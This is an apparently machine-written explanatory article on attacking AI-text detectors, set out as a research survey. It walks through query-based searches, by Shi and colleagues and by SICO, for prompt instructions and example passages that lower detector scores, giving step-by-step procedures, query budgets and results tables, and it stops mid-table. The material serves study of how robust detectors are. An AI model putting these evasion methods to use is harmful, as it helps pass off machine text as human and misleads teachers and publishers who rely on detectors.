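# Searching for instructions that evade AI-text detectors, with the detector's own score as feedback

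## Text detectors, text generators and the attacker's position

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given passage. Teachers and publishers use these scores to decide which texts to suspect. The generator is the language model that writes the text being tested. Its style depends partly on its instruction, which here means any natural-language text, such as rules or example passages, that a user adds to the prompt to change how the model writes. Some instructions lead to lower detector scores than others. Anyone who can submit texts to a detector can therefore try many instructions, keep those whose outputs score lowest, and try variations on them. Researchers have published automatic versions of this search since 2023.

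### How detectors compute a score

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, sort detectors into trained classifiers, statistical detectors and watermark detectors.

A trained classifier is a neural network that has learned from texts labelled as human or machine, and its score is the probability it assigns to the label "machine". Most commercial detectors seem to work this way. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) names Sapling, Scribbr and GPTZero as examples.

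A statistical detector needs no labelled texts, because it runs the passage through a language model and computes its score from the probability the model gives to each successive word. Generators mostly pick probable words, while people are less predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a passage well. DetectGPT, a statistical detector from 2023, rephrases the passage slightly and measures how far its probability drops. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) explains that small changes make a machine text markedly less probable but tend to leave a human text's probability about the same.

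A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the generator's owner planted. In the scheme that Shi and colleagues tested, the generator splits its vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each token (a word or piece of a word) and leans towards green. The detector counts the green tokens and reports the surplus in standard deviations:

score = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T the length of the text and γ the green share of the vocabulary. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance; one with 130 scores 4.2, which ordinary human writing would almost never reach. The drawback, as *Sem-Detect* (2026) points out, is that watermarking requires control over the generation process. According to *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), Gloaguen and colleagues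 tested several popular services in 2025 and found no strong evidence of watermarks. A new instruction does not by itself remove a watermark, since the generator still favours green tokens in whatever style it writes, so instruction search is mainly a problem for classifiers and statistical detectors.

A fourth kind of detector, a general-purpose language model given a prompt, has recently become competitive. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single passage and a fixed prompt that asked, among other things, for a score from 0 to 1, the share of the prose that a machine had produced. On 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector. Out of 9,687 English human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram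 none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs. Few detectors in research from 2023 and 2024 perform nearly this well, so evasion results from those years come from tests against weaker detectors.

### From a score to a verdict

Whoever runs a detector has to choose a threshold and treat every text that scores at or above it as machine-written. Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten texts (the numbers are invented):

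| Author | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| People | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.85 |
| A generator | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags four of the five machine texts, a detection rate of 80%. It also flags the human text that scored 0.85, so the false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 avoids flagging that human text, but only one machine text scores above 0.9, so the detection rate falls to 20%.

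AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates machine text from human text without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. The ten texts, five machine and five human, form 25 such pairs. The machine text at 0.95 outscores all five human texts, and each of the other four outscores four of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector scores human texts higher than machine texts more often than the reverse.

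This detector has an AUROC of 0.84 but catches only one machine text in five if no human text may be flagged. More data would not necessarily fix this. False positive rates between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the curve's width, so the detector's behaviour there can change the area under the curve by at most 0.01. Suppose that, of 1,000 human texts, 50 unusual ones score above every machine text and the other 950 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.95. A school that tolerates a 1% false positive rate can flag at most ten human texts, so its threshold must fall among the scores of those 50, above every machine text, and the detection rate is zero.

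A real detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few machine texts at a low false positive rate. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) ran seven detectors on text from four generators of that year, including GPT-4o. LogRank, which scores a passage by how highly a language model ranks each of its words, had an AUROC of 0.78 and caught 9% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from a pair of related models, had an AUROC only 0.07 higher, at 0.85, but caught 58%, about six times as many. On one task, a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 had a detection rate under 20%.

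Average accuracy can also hide a good detector. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) compares two hypothetical detectors. One identifies 1% of machine texts perfectly and guesses on the rest, and the other is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first ever gives a verdict worth acting on. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC in which the weight halves with every five-point rise in the false positive rate. Many papers report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, which is more useful for judging an attack.

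Scores from different detectors do not share a scale, so the same threshold can give very different results. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures on the human texts of RAID, a 2024 benchmark, where a threshold of 0.5 gave false positive rates of 0% for Binoculars, 23% for Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker relative of DetectGPT) and 96% for LLMDet. The operator has to set each detector's threshold on texts known to be human-written, which are getting harder to find. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and treats this as evidence against the companies' claims of false positive rates below 1%. That inference looks shaky, since some researchers in those years surely wrote their abstracts with a language model's help. Desai and colleagues counted false positives only on texts whose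 human authorship they could trust.

The detection rate also depends on the generator's task. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four small open models write texts from a topic and rewrite 1,800 human texts. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the texts written from a topic and 31% of the rewritten human texts, while Binoculars caught 94% and 15%. Perrone and Romano had deliberately written prompts that did not aim to evade detection. A low detection rate after an attack therefore proves little unless the study also reports the rate for the same task without the attack.

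### Who attacks detectors, and with what access

*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) describes commercial "humanizers", which rewrite machine text so that it passes as human, and monthly leaderboards that test 11 to 14 of them against 5 to 7 commercial detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the texts that one such tool had rewritten. This is compatible with the 97% detection rate that Desai and colleagues measured for a version of Pangram, because a detector can do very well on ordinary output and badly on text altered to evade it.

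People have different motives for evading detectors, but they all use the same methods. Meng and colleagues give the example of a fraudster whose phishing emails have to get through a filter. David and Gervais (2025), in *AuthorMist*, argue from privacy, since a writer who used a language model for legitimate help may be penalized because of a detector's score. Researchers attack detectors to find out how far to rely on them and to show developers which weaknesses to fix.

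The attacker can prompt a generator and query a detector, where a query means submitting one text and receiving an answer. The attacker is usually assumed to have black-box access, meaning they see the answers but cannot inspect the detector's parameters or its gradients, which would show how each small change to the input moves the score. The generator G turns a task X and an instruction p into a text Y = G(X, p), and the detector f flags Y if f(Y) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. The attacker wants f(Y) to fall below τ on as many tasks as possible.

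Y must also still serve the original text's purpose. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could submit any human-written paragraph on another subject. *MASH* (Gu, Li and Hu, 2026) expresses this condition as two constraints, a minimum similarity in meaning to the original text and a minimum fluency.

The search detector, whose answers guide the attacker's search, may differ from the target detector, which the attacker wants to evade. A student, for instance, may have no access to the university's detector and practise on a free one. Evasion transfers if it carries over from the search detector to the target detector. A fair test of transfer uses a held-out detector, one that the attacker never queried during the search.

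### What the detector's answers can shape

Detector feedback can steer changes to the finished text, to the generator's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) or to the instruction.

Word substitution changes a text after it has been generated. Shi and colleagues ask a language model for synonyms that suit the context, make many altered copies, keep those with the lowest detector scores and combine their substitutions to produce the next generation of copies. The attacker has to repeat this process, with new queries, for every text. A guided paraphraser requires most of the effort at the start, because the attacker trains a second model once and then passes every machine-generated text through it.

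MASH, from January 2026, is a paraphraser of this sort with only about 0.1 billion parameters. It first learns to convert machine style back into human style from human passages paired with machine rewrites. Preference training then treats the human passage as the better answer and the paraphraser's own detected attempts as the worse ones. Gu and colleagues report that on average 92% of its outputs passed as human across six text collections and five detectors. GradEscape trains a similarly small paraphraser with the detector's gradients. If the attacker can only submit queries, it uses the gradients of a copy built from the detector's outputs.

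AuthorMist, from March 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser, with a reward that rises as the detector's score falls. David and Gervais trained six versions, each against one detector. Their results table shows 92% to 100% of texts passing the targeted detector, but their abstract gives a range of 78.6% to 96.2%, and it is unclear why the two differ. An older OpenAI detector had passed every machine text before paraphrasing, so the 96% pass rate afterwards was slightly worse for the attacker. Against GPTZero, 92% of the paraphrased texts passed, but the AUROC was still 0.79. Most of those texts still scored higher than the typical human text, so a lower threshold might have caught many of them.

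All of these systems leave the generator unchanged, whereas Nicks and colleagues fine-tuned it. They had Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, write two continuations for each of thousands of prompts, used the detector's score to pick the more human-looking one, and trained the model to prefer it, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Less than a day of training lowered the AUROC of OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector from 0.84 to 0.63. The model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 8.7 to 9.0, which suggests little damage. With the weakest penalty, however, a model tuned against GPTZero lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.06 but had a perplexity of 29.8 and wrote nonsense. This method also requires a generator whose weights the attacker can change, which usually rules out the leading commercial models.

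An attacker who changes the instruction doesn't need to alter the generator's weights or edit its output. The generator writes a new text, and Shi and colleagues require only that it be a plausible response to the same request, not that it keep the original's meaning as a paraphrase must. After the search, the attacker can reuse the instruction on other tasks of the same type without querying the detector again.

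The obvious instruction, to sound as human as possible, does not work. When Tufts and colleagues gave it to their generators, detection rates mostly stayed about the same, and in the few cases where they changed, the text generally became easier to detect. An attacker has to search for a less obvious instruction, using the detector's scores as feedback.

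## What the attacker learns from each query

Spammers faced a similar problem with email filters twenty years ago. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries an attacker needs to find an input that a classifier misjudges. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the whole classifier, which Lowd and Meek thought unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can then submit any other message and see whether it gets through. They call each submission a membership query. In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers, so a detector under black-box access is an oracle.

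### The spam filter as an oracle

The spammer has an ideal message, and every change to it weakens the sales pitch. Let c(x) be 1 if the filter blocks message x and 0 if it lets x through, and let a(x) be the cost of the changes, in the simplest case the number of words added or removed. The spammer's problem is then:

minimise a(x), subject to c(x) = 0

Many spam filters are linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word present and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always get past such a filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the vocabulary. Their algorithm starts with a legitimate message and counts each difference from the spam the attacker wants to send as a change. It undoes any change the message doesn't need to pass, then looks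 for two changes that a single new one can replace, and stops when neither step works. If some passing message had fewer than half as many changes, at least one of them would have to lower the score by more than the two weakest current changes combined, so the algorithm would have made that swap before stopping.

Lowd and Meek tested their algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median successful run changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries to pass one filter, and changed 10 words and used 119,000 queries to pass the other. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000 but required slightly more word changes. The query counts are high partly because Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing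 Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to a wider family of classifiers and showed that an attacker can find a nearly optimal input without working out where the classifier's decision boundary runs. An attacker can therefore evade a classifier with much less knowledge than they would need to copy it.

Searching for an instruction differs from the spammer's search in two ways. First, the spammer picks every word of the message, but the attacker picks only the instruction and leaves the words to the generator, so the same instruction can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Lowd and Meek left open whether their results hold when the answers are noisy. Second, the attacker wants an instruction that works on many tasks, while the spammer needs only one message to get through. Each query tests only one text, so judging an instruction takes many queries.

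### What an answer contains

The least a detector can return is a yes or a no. Researchers who study attacks on text classifiers call this the hard-label setting, and they call it the soft-label setting when the attacker sees scores; *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses both terms. A yes or no carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. The attacker learns that a text failed but not how narrowly.

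An attacker who sees only the detector's label, not its score, can sometimes make up for this with more queries. If the attacker can vary an input smoothly, each query can halve the range that contains the point where the label changes. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. Lowd and Meek used this method on classifiers with continuous features to measure each feature's weight. It doesn't work well for instructions, because they can't be varied smoothly, and rewording one may move the score in either direction.

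A coarse band says somewhat more. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a free detector that sorted each text into one of five bands. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists the cut-offs, along with the share of texts that fell into each band in a "challenge set" that OpenAI used for evaluation:

| Band: machine-written? | Score | Human texts | Machine texts |
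|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.10 | 5% | 2% |
| Unlikely | 0.10 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% |
| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.90 | 50% | 34% |
| Possibly | 0.90 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% |

Based on these shares, learning a machine text's band gives the attacker about 2.0 bits on average, compared with 0.8 bits for learning only whether the text is in the top band. However, the bands vary greatly in width. Lowering a score from 0.91 to 0.89 moves the text from "possibly" to "unclear", but the attacker sees no further change if the score then falls to 0.46. The attacker can reasonably stop once a text reaches this middle band, where it already looks like an ordinary human text, since half of the human texts in the table were "unclear" and only 5% were "very unlikely".

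OpenAI's detector was weak. Its headline figures, 26% of machine texts caught and 9% of human texts wrongly flagged, count only texts in the top score band as flagged. Shi and colleagues, who attacked the detector in July 2023, counted every text that scored 0.9 or more. At that threshold, it would have caught 54% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 30% of human texts in the challenge set. OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy, so results against it are only of historical interest.

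A numeric score shows the attacker whether a change helped, even when the verdict stays the same. How useful this is depends on how the scores are spread. If a detector gives almost every machine text 0.99 or above and rounds to two decimals, its score adds little to its verdict.

Some detectors also highlight suspicious sentences. An attacker with only a document score would need 21 queries to get the same information about a 20-sentence text, one for the whole text and 20 for versions that each have a different sentence removed. Highlights give a rough version of this information in one query. They are most useful to someone editing a finished text, since they show where to edit. An attacker searching for an instruction must also work out what the highlighted sentences in many outputs have in common and put that into words the generator can follow. Neither highlights nor scores are strictly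 more informative, because highlights give a location and scores give an amount.

Commercial detectors may now return both a label and a score. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that Pangram's API labels each window of a text as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Pangram then uses the window results to calculate a figure for the whole document. This gives an attacker much more information than the five bands OpenAI's detector used in 2023.

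### Two ways to grade an instruction

To compare instructions, an attacker has to turn many answers into one number. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection*, average the scores. Their method, SICO, searches for example passages to put in the prompt. In the notation used above, with n tasks X₁ to Xₙ, it maximises

U(p) = 1 − (1/n) Σ f(G(Xᵢ, p))

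so an instruction does well if its outputs have a low mean score. SICO uses 32 tasks. Shi and colleagues instead count how many outputs the detector flags, and minimise

R(p) = (1/n) Σ 1[f(G(Xᵢ, p)) ≥ τ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the score reaches the threshold τ and 0 if it doesn't. They use 50 tasks. R(p) is the detection rate, which is what the attacker cares about in the end, and calculating it takes nothing more than yes-or-no answers.

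Its weakness shows up when every output is still above the threshold. Here are four invented instructions, each tried on four tasks with a threshold of 0.9:

| Instruction | Scores | Mean score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.975 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.93, 0.92, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.92 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.99, 0.97, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.93 | 2 of 4 |
| D | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.02 | 0.74 | 3 of 4 |

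B is better than A because all four of its outputs score close to the threshold, and a small further change might bring them all below it. The share flagged is the same for both, so a search guided only by that number cannot distinguish them and may well continue from A. Using the mean score instead would lead the search to keep B.

The mean ranks D far ahead of the others because of one very low score, although the detector flags three of D's four outputs and only two of C's. An attacker who used the mean to choose the final instruction would pick D and get caught more often than with C. It would make sense to use the mean early in a search, while most outputs are still failing, and switch to the share of flagged outputs at the end.

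Shi and colleagues' method compares instructions by the share of their outputs that are flagged, but it also keeps earlier outputs in a queue sorted by raw score and uses the lowest-scoring ones as style examples for the next candidates. A lower score can therefore influence the search even when the output is still flagged, but the attack as published needs scores and not just verdicts. The search was also easier because their detector flagged only 30% of outputs on one dataset and 54% on the other before the attack. A detector that catches 97% of machine texts, as the best ones in Desai and colleagues' tests did, would flag 48 or 49 outputs out of 50 at the start, so most early candidates would look equally bad.

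### Luck in the measurements

An attacker who measures the same instruction twice may get detection rates of 24% and 36% even if the detector hasn't changed. A generator normally picks each word at random from the probable ones, so a second attempt at the same task gives a different text with a different score. The two measurements may also use different tasks, and detectors recognise machine writing more reliably on some subjects than on others.

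*Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) trained a small Llama model to evade a detector and tested it on 66 prompts. When the model wrote one text per prompt, 39 texts passed as human (59%). When it could write up to ten per prompt and keep one that passed, it succeeded on 65 prompts (98.5%). The model and prompts were the same in both cases, so most of the single-attempt failures were due to random variation in the model's output. A rate achieved with ten tries therefore shouldn't be compared with a rate from one. Lu and colleagues allowed each method one attempt per text because an attacker who can't query the target detector can't tell which attempt to keep.

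The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual results and n is the number of independent tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, studied this problem for instruction search in general, without detectors. On a benchmark of graduate-level questions, σ was about 0.48, so a test on ten questions had a standard error of about 15 points. Their method measures σ on 16 examples, then sets the number of examples to (σ/e)², where e is the standard error they will accept. For yes-or-no results with a true rate of 30%, σ is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46, so an attacker would need 525 tasks per instruction to estimate that rate with a standard error of two points.

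An attacker learns more by using queries on new tasks than on repeated attempts at old ones. Suppose the true detection rate is 30%, and the randomness in generating each text and the choice of tasks each account for half the variance. Testing fifty texts on fifty tasks estimates the rate with a standard error of 6.5 points. Testing fifty texts on ten tasks, with five attempts at each, raises the standard error to 11.2 points, because the repeats average out the randomness in generation but the estimate still depends on only ten tasks.

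Using the same tasks for every instruction also helps, because a hard set of tasks then affects them all equally. SICO and the search by Shi and colleagues both do this. If half the variance again comes from differences between tasks, and hard tasks are equally hard for every instruction, the standard error of the difference between two instructions falls from 9.2 points to 6.5. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, keeping the same examples throughout a search improved the final result by 1.4 points.

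None of this removes the error that comes from picking a winner. Take ten instructions that are equally good, each with a true detection rate of 30%, and measure each on 50 independent tasks. The standard error of each measurement is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065, or about 6.5 points

Most of the results will lie between 23% and 37%. The attacker keeps the lowest, and the lowest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 10 points, below the true value. The winner will therefore appear to have a detection rate of about 20% when its real rate is 30%, like all the others. With 50 equally good candidates, the winner would look about 15 points better than it is. Under the assumptions of the previous paragraph, sharing the tasks among ten candidates shrinks the winner's lead due to luck from 10 points to 7. However, all ten may now look better or worse than they are because the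 shared tasks happened to be easy or hard.

So the winning instruction has to be measured again on tasks not used in the search. In the example, its expected detection rate on those tasks is 30% again, and the apparent gain disappears. The new measurement also has a chance error, about 4.6 points on 100 tasks, but selection hasn't biased it in the attacker's favour. Shi and colleagues searched on 50 training tasks and reported results on 100 test tasks. On one of their datasets the detection rate fell from 30% to 5%, a drop about five times its standard error and too large to plausibly be luck. A claimed improvement of eight or ten points, measured on the tasks used for the search, would be very weak evidence of a real gain.

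Real searches seem to pick instructions that are only slightly better than the other candidates. On fresh examples, the instruction that Liu and colleagues' method selected beat the average of its own candidates by a median of 1.7 points. Across the six methods they compared, between 7% and 30% of the rewritten instructions they selected scored more than a point below the starting instruction, "You are a helpful assistant." The tests covered question answering, coding and following instructions. The arithmetic of selection is the same when the aim is to evade a detector, but the differences between candidates may be larger.

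### The price of a search

Shi and colleagues' settings allow a rough count of queries. Their search runs for five rounds and tries about ten candidates a round, five with a new example passage and five with a new wording of the instruction. It tests each on 50 tasks. It also begins by scoring 50 ordinary outputs. As arithmetic from these settings, and not a figure that they report, the total is

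50 + 5 × 10 × 50 = 2,550 detector queries

Once the instruction is found, using it takes no more detector queries, whereas the word-substitution attack takes 70 for every text. That attack needs 2,520 queries for 36 texts and 2,590 for 37, so the instruction search uses fewer queries in total for 37 or more texts.

Other methods need far fewer queries per text. One baseline in *StealthRL* (2026) writes paraphrases of a text, checks four of them with a detector and keeps the lowest-scoring one that is close enough in meaning. At four queries a text, an attacker would have to process 638 texts before the instruction search used fewer queries overall. Neither break-even point accounts for how well the attacks work.

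Generator calls need a separate count because an attacker may pay for them even if the detector is free. In the instruction search, each of the 2,550 queries requires a newly generated text, and rewording the instruction takes up to 25 more calls. Word substitution needs the generator only for the original text and for lists of synonyms. Assuming the synonyms take five calls per text, the instruction search needs fewer generator calls than word substitution only after about 515 texts, whereas it needs fewer detector queries after 37. An attacker with a paid generator and a free detector might therefore prefer word substitution for up to a few hundred texts.

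| Attack by Shi and colleagues | Before the first text | For each text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction search, detector queries | about 2,550 | 0 |
| Instruction search, generator calls | about 2,575 | 1 |
| Word substitution, detector queries | 0 | 70 |
| Word substitution, generator calls | 0 | 1, plus calls for synonyms |

The attacker has to repeat the initial search whenever the type of task changes. Shi and colleagues ran one search for news articles and another for answers to questions. In the setting Liu and colleagues studied, an instruction on average gained 7.1 points on the task it was found for and lost 0.3 on others. A student who writes essays, lab reports and application letters might need three searches, and would have to write more than a hundred texts before they saved any queries compared with word substitution. The attacker may also have to search again if the detector's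 owner retrains it. Lowd and Meek had already asked whether knowing how to defeat a classifier would still be useful later.

The costs in these studies are small. Lu and colleagues spent about one dollar building each SICO prompt with GPT-3.5 in 2023, and Gu and colleagues paid less than $20 for all their queries to commercial detectors. Price alone would not have stopped anyone from repeating this work, but a limit on the number of queries might. According to *SEP-Attack*, the large number of queries that such attacks require is hard to achieve in practice.

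### Why search on a different detector

An attacker can avoid these limits by running a free detector on their own computer. Each query then uses a little electricity and computing time, and nobody else sees the texts. The local detector returns a full score even if the target detector shows only a verdict. It also stays the same for the whole search, whereas a commercial service can change or close halfway through. Shi and colleagues chose OpenAI's classifier partly because it was free to query, but it became unavailable within weeks.

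Free queries make more wasteful searches practical. SICO scores each complete prompt on 32 tasks. It does this for five descriptions of human style at the beginning, for the initial prompt, and for one new prompt in each of six rounds. Its settings therefore imply 12 × 32 = 384 queries. In between, it scores every candidate replacement for the words and sentences of eight example passages, which takes many more. Lu and colleagues ran most of their searches on a local RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers, so these queries were free, but they still had to pay for calls to the generator.

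Sometimes the attacker can't query the target detector and has to use a substitute. Tommasel and Rodriguez entered a competition whose organisers kept the judging detectors hidden. They modelled their substitute on one of the best detectors from the year before, but used a much smaller language model because the original needed too much memory. The substitute had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed machine texts and false alarms) of 99% on the earlier competition's validation texts. They assumed that the new detectors would rely on similar regularities in machine writing. But thousands of queries taught them much less about the hidden detectors than about the substitute. Their generator got 98.5% of its texts past the substitute, while their two entries finished only sixth and seventh against the hidden detectors.

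## Searching for example passages that lower the score

An attacker can use detector scores to rank instructions, but also needs a source of new instructions worth testing. Two methods from 2023 use example passages for this. They rely on in-context learning, a language model's tendency to write in the manner of the examples in its prompt. An example can pass on features of style that nobody has described, so the attacker doesn't have to know which features affect the score. Shi and colleagues pick whole passages from the generator's earlier output, while Lu and colleagues edit passages piece by piece until they score low.

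### Reusing the lowest-scoring outputs

Shi and colleagues add two things to the prompt: a sentence that asks the generator to imitate the style and wording of a passage, and the passage itself, which they call the reference. They wrote the first version of the sentence by hand. The search then runs as follows:

1. The generator completes 50 training tasks without any addition to the prompt. The detector scores the outputs, which form a queue with the lowest score at the front.
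2. The attacker takes the first five texts out of the queue and tries each as the reference. For each one, the generator completes all 50 tasks again, and the attacker keeps the reference with the fewest flagged outputs.
3. The generator rewords the style sentence in five ways. The attacker tests these on the same tasks, together with the reference from step 2, and keeps the best.
4. All outputs from steps 2 and 3 join the queue, and the search returns to step 2. It stops after five rounds.

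The references can improve from round to round because the queue keeps growing. Suppose the lowest-scoring ordinary output gets 0.60. With that text as the reference, a few new outputs might score 0.45, which moves them to the front of the queue and makes them references in the next round. By the start of the fifth round, up to 2,050 texts have entered the queue, so its five lowest are likely to be much more unusual than the five lowest of the original 50. A low-scoring text isn't always a good reference, because it may score low due to its subject or to chance wording that the generator won't repeat on other tasks, so the search tries every reference on all 50 tasks.

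The generator wrote every reference. The search ended with a passage about a footballer's ankle operation for news articles and an explanation of why metal feels cold for questions. The final style sentences were stiff rewordings of the handwritten one, with the same meaning, so most of the improvement probably came from the references. However, Shi and colleagues did not test the references and style sentences separately.

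The generator sometimes copied text from the reference. Copying makes it easy to get a low score because the reference itself scored low, but the copied sentences don't answer the new task. The search therefore discards a prompt if more than 20% of the reference's words, excluding stop words such as "the" and "of", appear in the output.

Newer evidence suggests that such a filter matters. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) had Google's Gemini rewrite machine-written answers in the style of a named author, with a sample of the author's work in the prompt. They scored the results with a detector from QuillBot, a writing-software company. Rewrites that took under 5% of their five-word sequences from the sample averaged 15.2%, and those that took more than 20% averaged 1.5%. The correlation doesn't prove that copying lowered the scores, but a search with no filter could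 easily end up favouring prompts that encourage copying. Shi and colleagues' filter is also fairly lenient. If a generator copied one sentence from a ten-sentence reference, it would reuse only about 10% of the reference's words, and the prompt would stay in the search.

Shi and colleagues ran the search with ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) against OpenAI's 2023 classifier, on two sets of tasks. For XSum, ChatGPT continued a news article from its first sentence, and for ELI5 it answered questions that needed long explanations. The table compares the results on the test tasks with those of other attacks on the same detector.

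| Attack | XSum: AUROC | XSum: detection rate | ELI5: AUROC | ELI5: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 30% | 0.871 | 54% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases its own text | 0.800 | 14% | 0.762 | 27% |
| Instruction search | 0.549 | 5% | 0.667 | 21% |
| Random synonyms, no detector queries | 0.699 | 2% | 0.590 | 2% |
| Synonyms chosen with detector scores | 0.434 | 0% | 0.315 | 0% |

On news articles, the instruction brought the detector's performance close to chance. The result for questions is much less impressive. ChatGPT got the detection rate down to 27% by paraphrasing its own answers, and the instruction found by search lowered it only six points further. With 100 tasks per attack, that difference is about one standard error. However, the AUROC was about 0.1 lower with the searched instruction than with paraphrasing.

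Random synonyms, which need no detector queries, lowered the detection rate to 2% on both collections, but they also made the text worse, producing phrases like "The motive why we do not yet have a cable provider". Because this detector was so easy to evade, a 5% detection rate against it is weak evidence that a search is powerful. Shi and colleagues report no results for their handwritten sentence with a randomly chosen reference. That comparison would have separated the effect of the search from that of asking for any change of style.

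### Editing the examples

Lu and colleagues published the SICO (Substitution-based In-Context example Optimization) method in 2024. Its prompt is longer and consists of a description of human style, the task instruction and eight examples, each with a task and an answer. To build it, the attacker needs eight tasks that both a person and the generator have already answered, and 32 other tasks for testing prompts.

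GPT-3.5 first reads the eight pairs of answers and describes what distinguishes the human ones. It does this five times, and SICO keeps the description that gives the lowest mean score on the 32 test tasks. The description doesn't have to be true. In one description, for reviews of businesses, GPT-3.5 wrote that people generally write shorter reviews than machines do, but in the data of Lu and colleagues, the human reviews averaged 834 characters and the machine reviews 505.

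GPT-3.5 then paraphrases its own eight answers, using the description as a guide, and these paraphrases become the first version of the examples. SICO therefore optimises text written by GPT-3.5 and uses the human answers only to produce the description, although Ameen and colleagues describe SICO as optimising human-written examples.

SICO then runs six rounds of editing, alternating between sentences and words. In a word round, it looks up synonyms for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in WordNet, a lexical database. Each synonym has to be the same part of speech as the original, and a small language model removes those that don't fit the context. In a sentence round, GPT-3.5 suggests paraphrases of each sentence, again using the description as a guide. These paraphrases can change the sentence's structure as well as its vocabulary.

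SICO tests each replacement separately, with the rest of the example unchanged, and records which option at each position gives the lowest detector score. It then makes all the best replacements at once. Suppose an example scores 0.80, one synonym alone lowers the score to 0.60, and another alone lowers it to 0.65. SICO uses both without testing them together, and the resulting score might be 0.50 or 0.75. For an example with 40 replaceable words and five synonyms for each, testing replacements separately takes 200 queries, while testing every combination would take more than 10³¹.

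A low-scoring example is useful only if it lowers the score of the texts that the generator writes after reading it. A rare synonym might lower an example's score without affecting the generator's style. At the end of each round, SICO therefore puts the eight edited examples into the prompt, has the generator complete the 32 test tasks and calculates the mean score of the resulting texts. If this improves on the best prompt's score so far, the new examples replace the old ones. Otherwise SICO discards all eight edits and starts the next round from the previous examples.

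This test uses only detector scores. SICO restricts the edits to synonyms and paraphrases, which keeps the examples close to their original meaning, but it never checks whether the generator's new texts keep their original meaning. *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) groups SICO with other attacks that use detector feedback. Its own method trains the paraphraser with an explicit constraint to preserve meaning.

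An attacker can use SICO in two ways. In the direct version, the generator completes the task with the optimised prompt. In the paraphrasing version, it first writes an ordinary answer and then rewrites it, using examples that pair a machine text with its optimised paraphrase. Lu and colleagues tested both versions on academic writing (GPT-3.5 continued Wikipedia paragraphs from their first 30 words), question answering, and fake reviews. The detector used in the search was the RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers. The table shows its performance before and after the attack on 200 human and 200 machine texts per task, with detection rates at a 5% false positive rate.

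| Task | Measure | No attack | SICO, direct | SICO, paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | AUROC | 0.908 | 0.242 | 0.239 |
| | Detection rate | 71% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Questions | AUROC | 0.981 | 0.668 | 0.407 |
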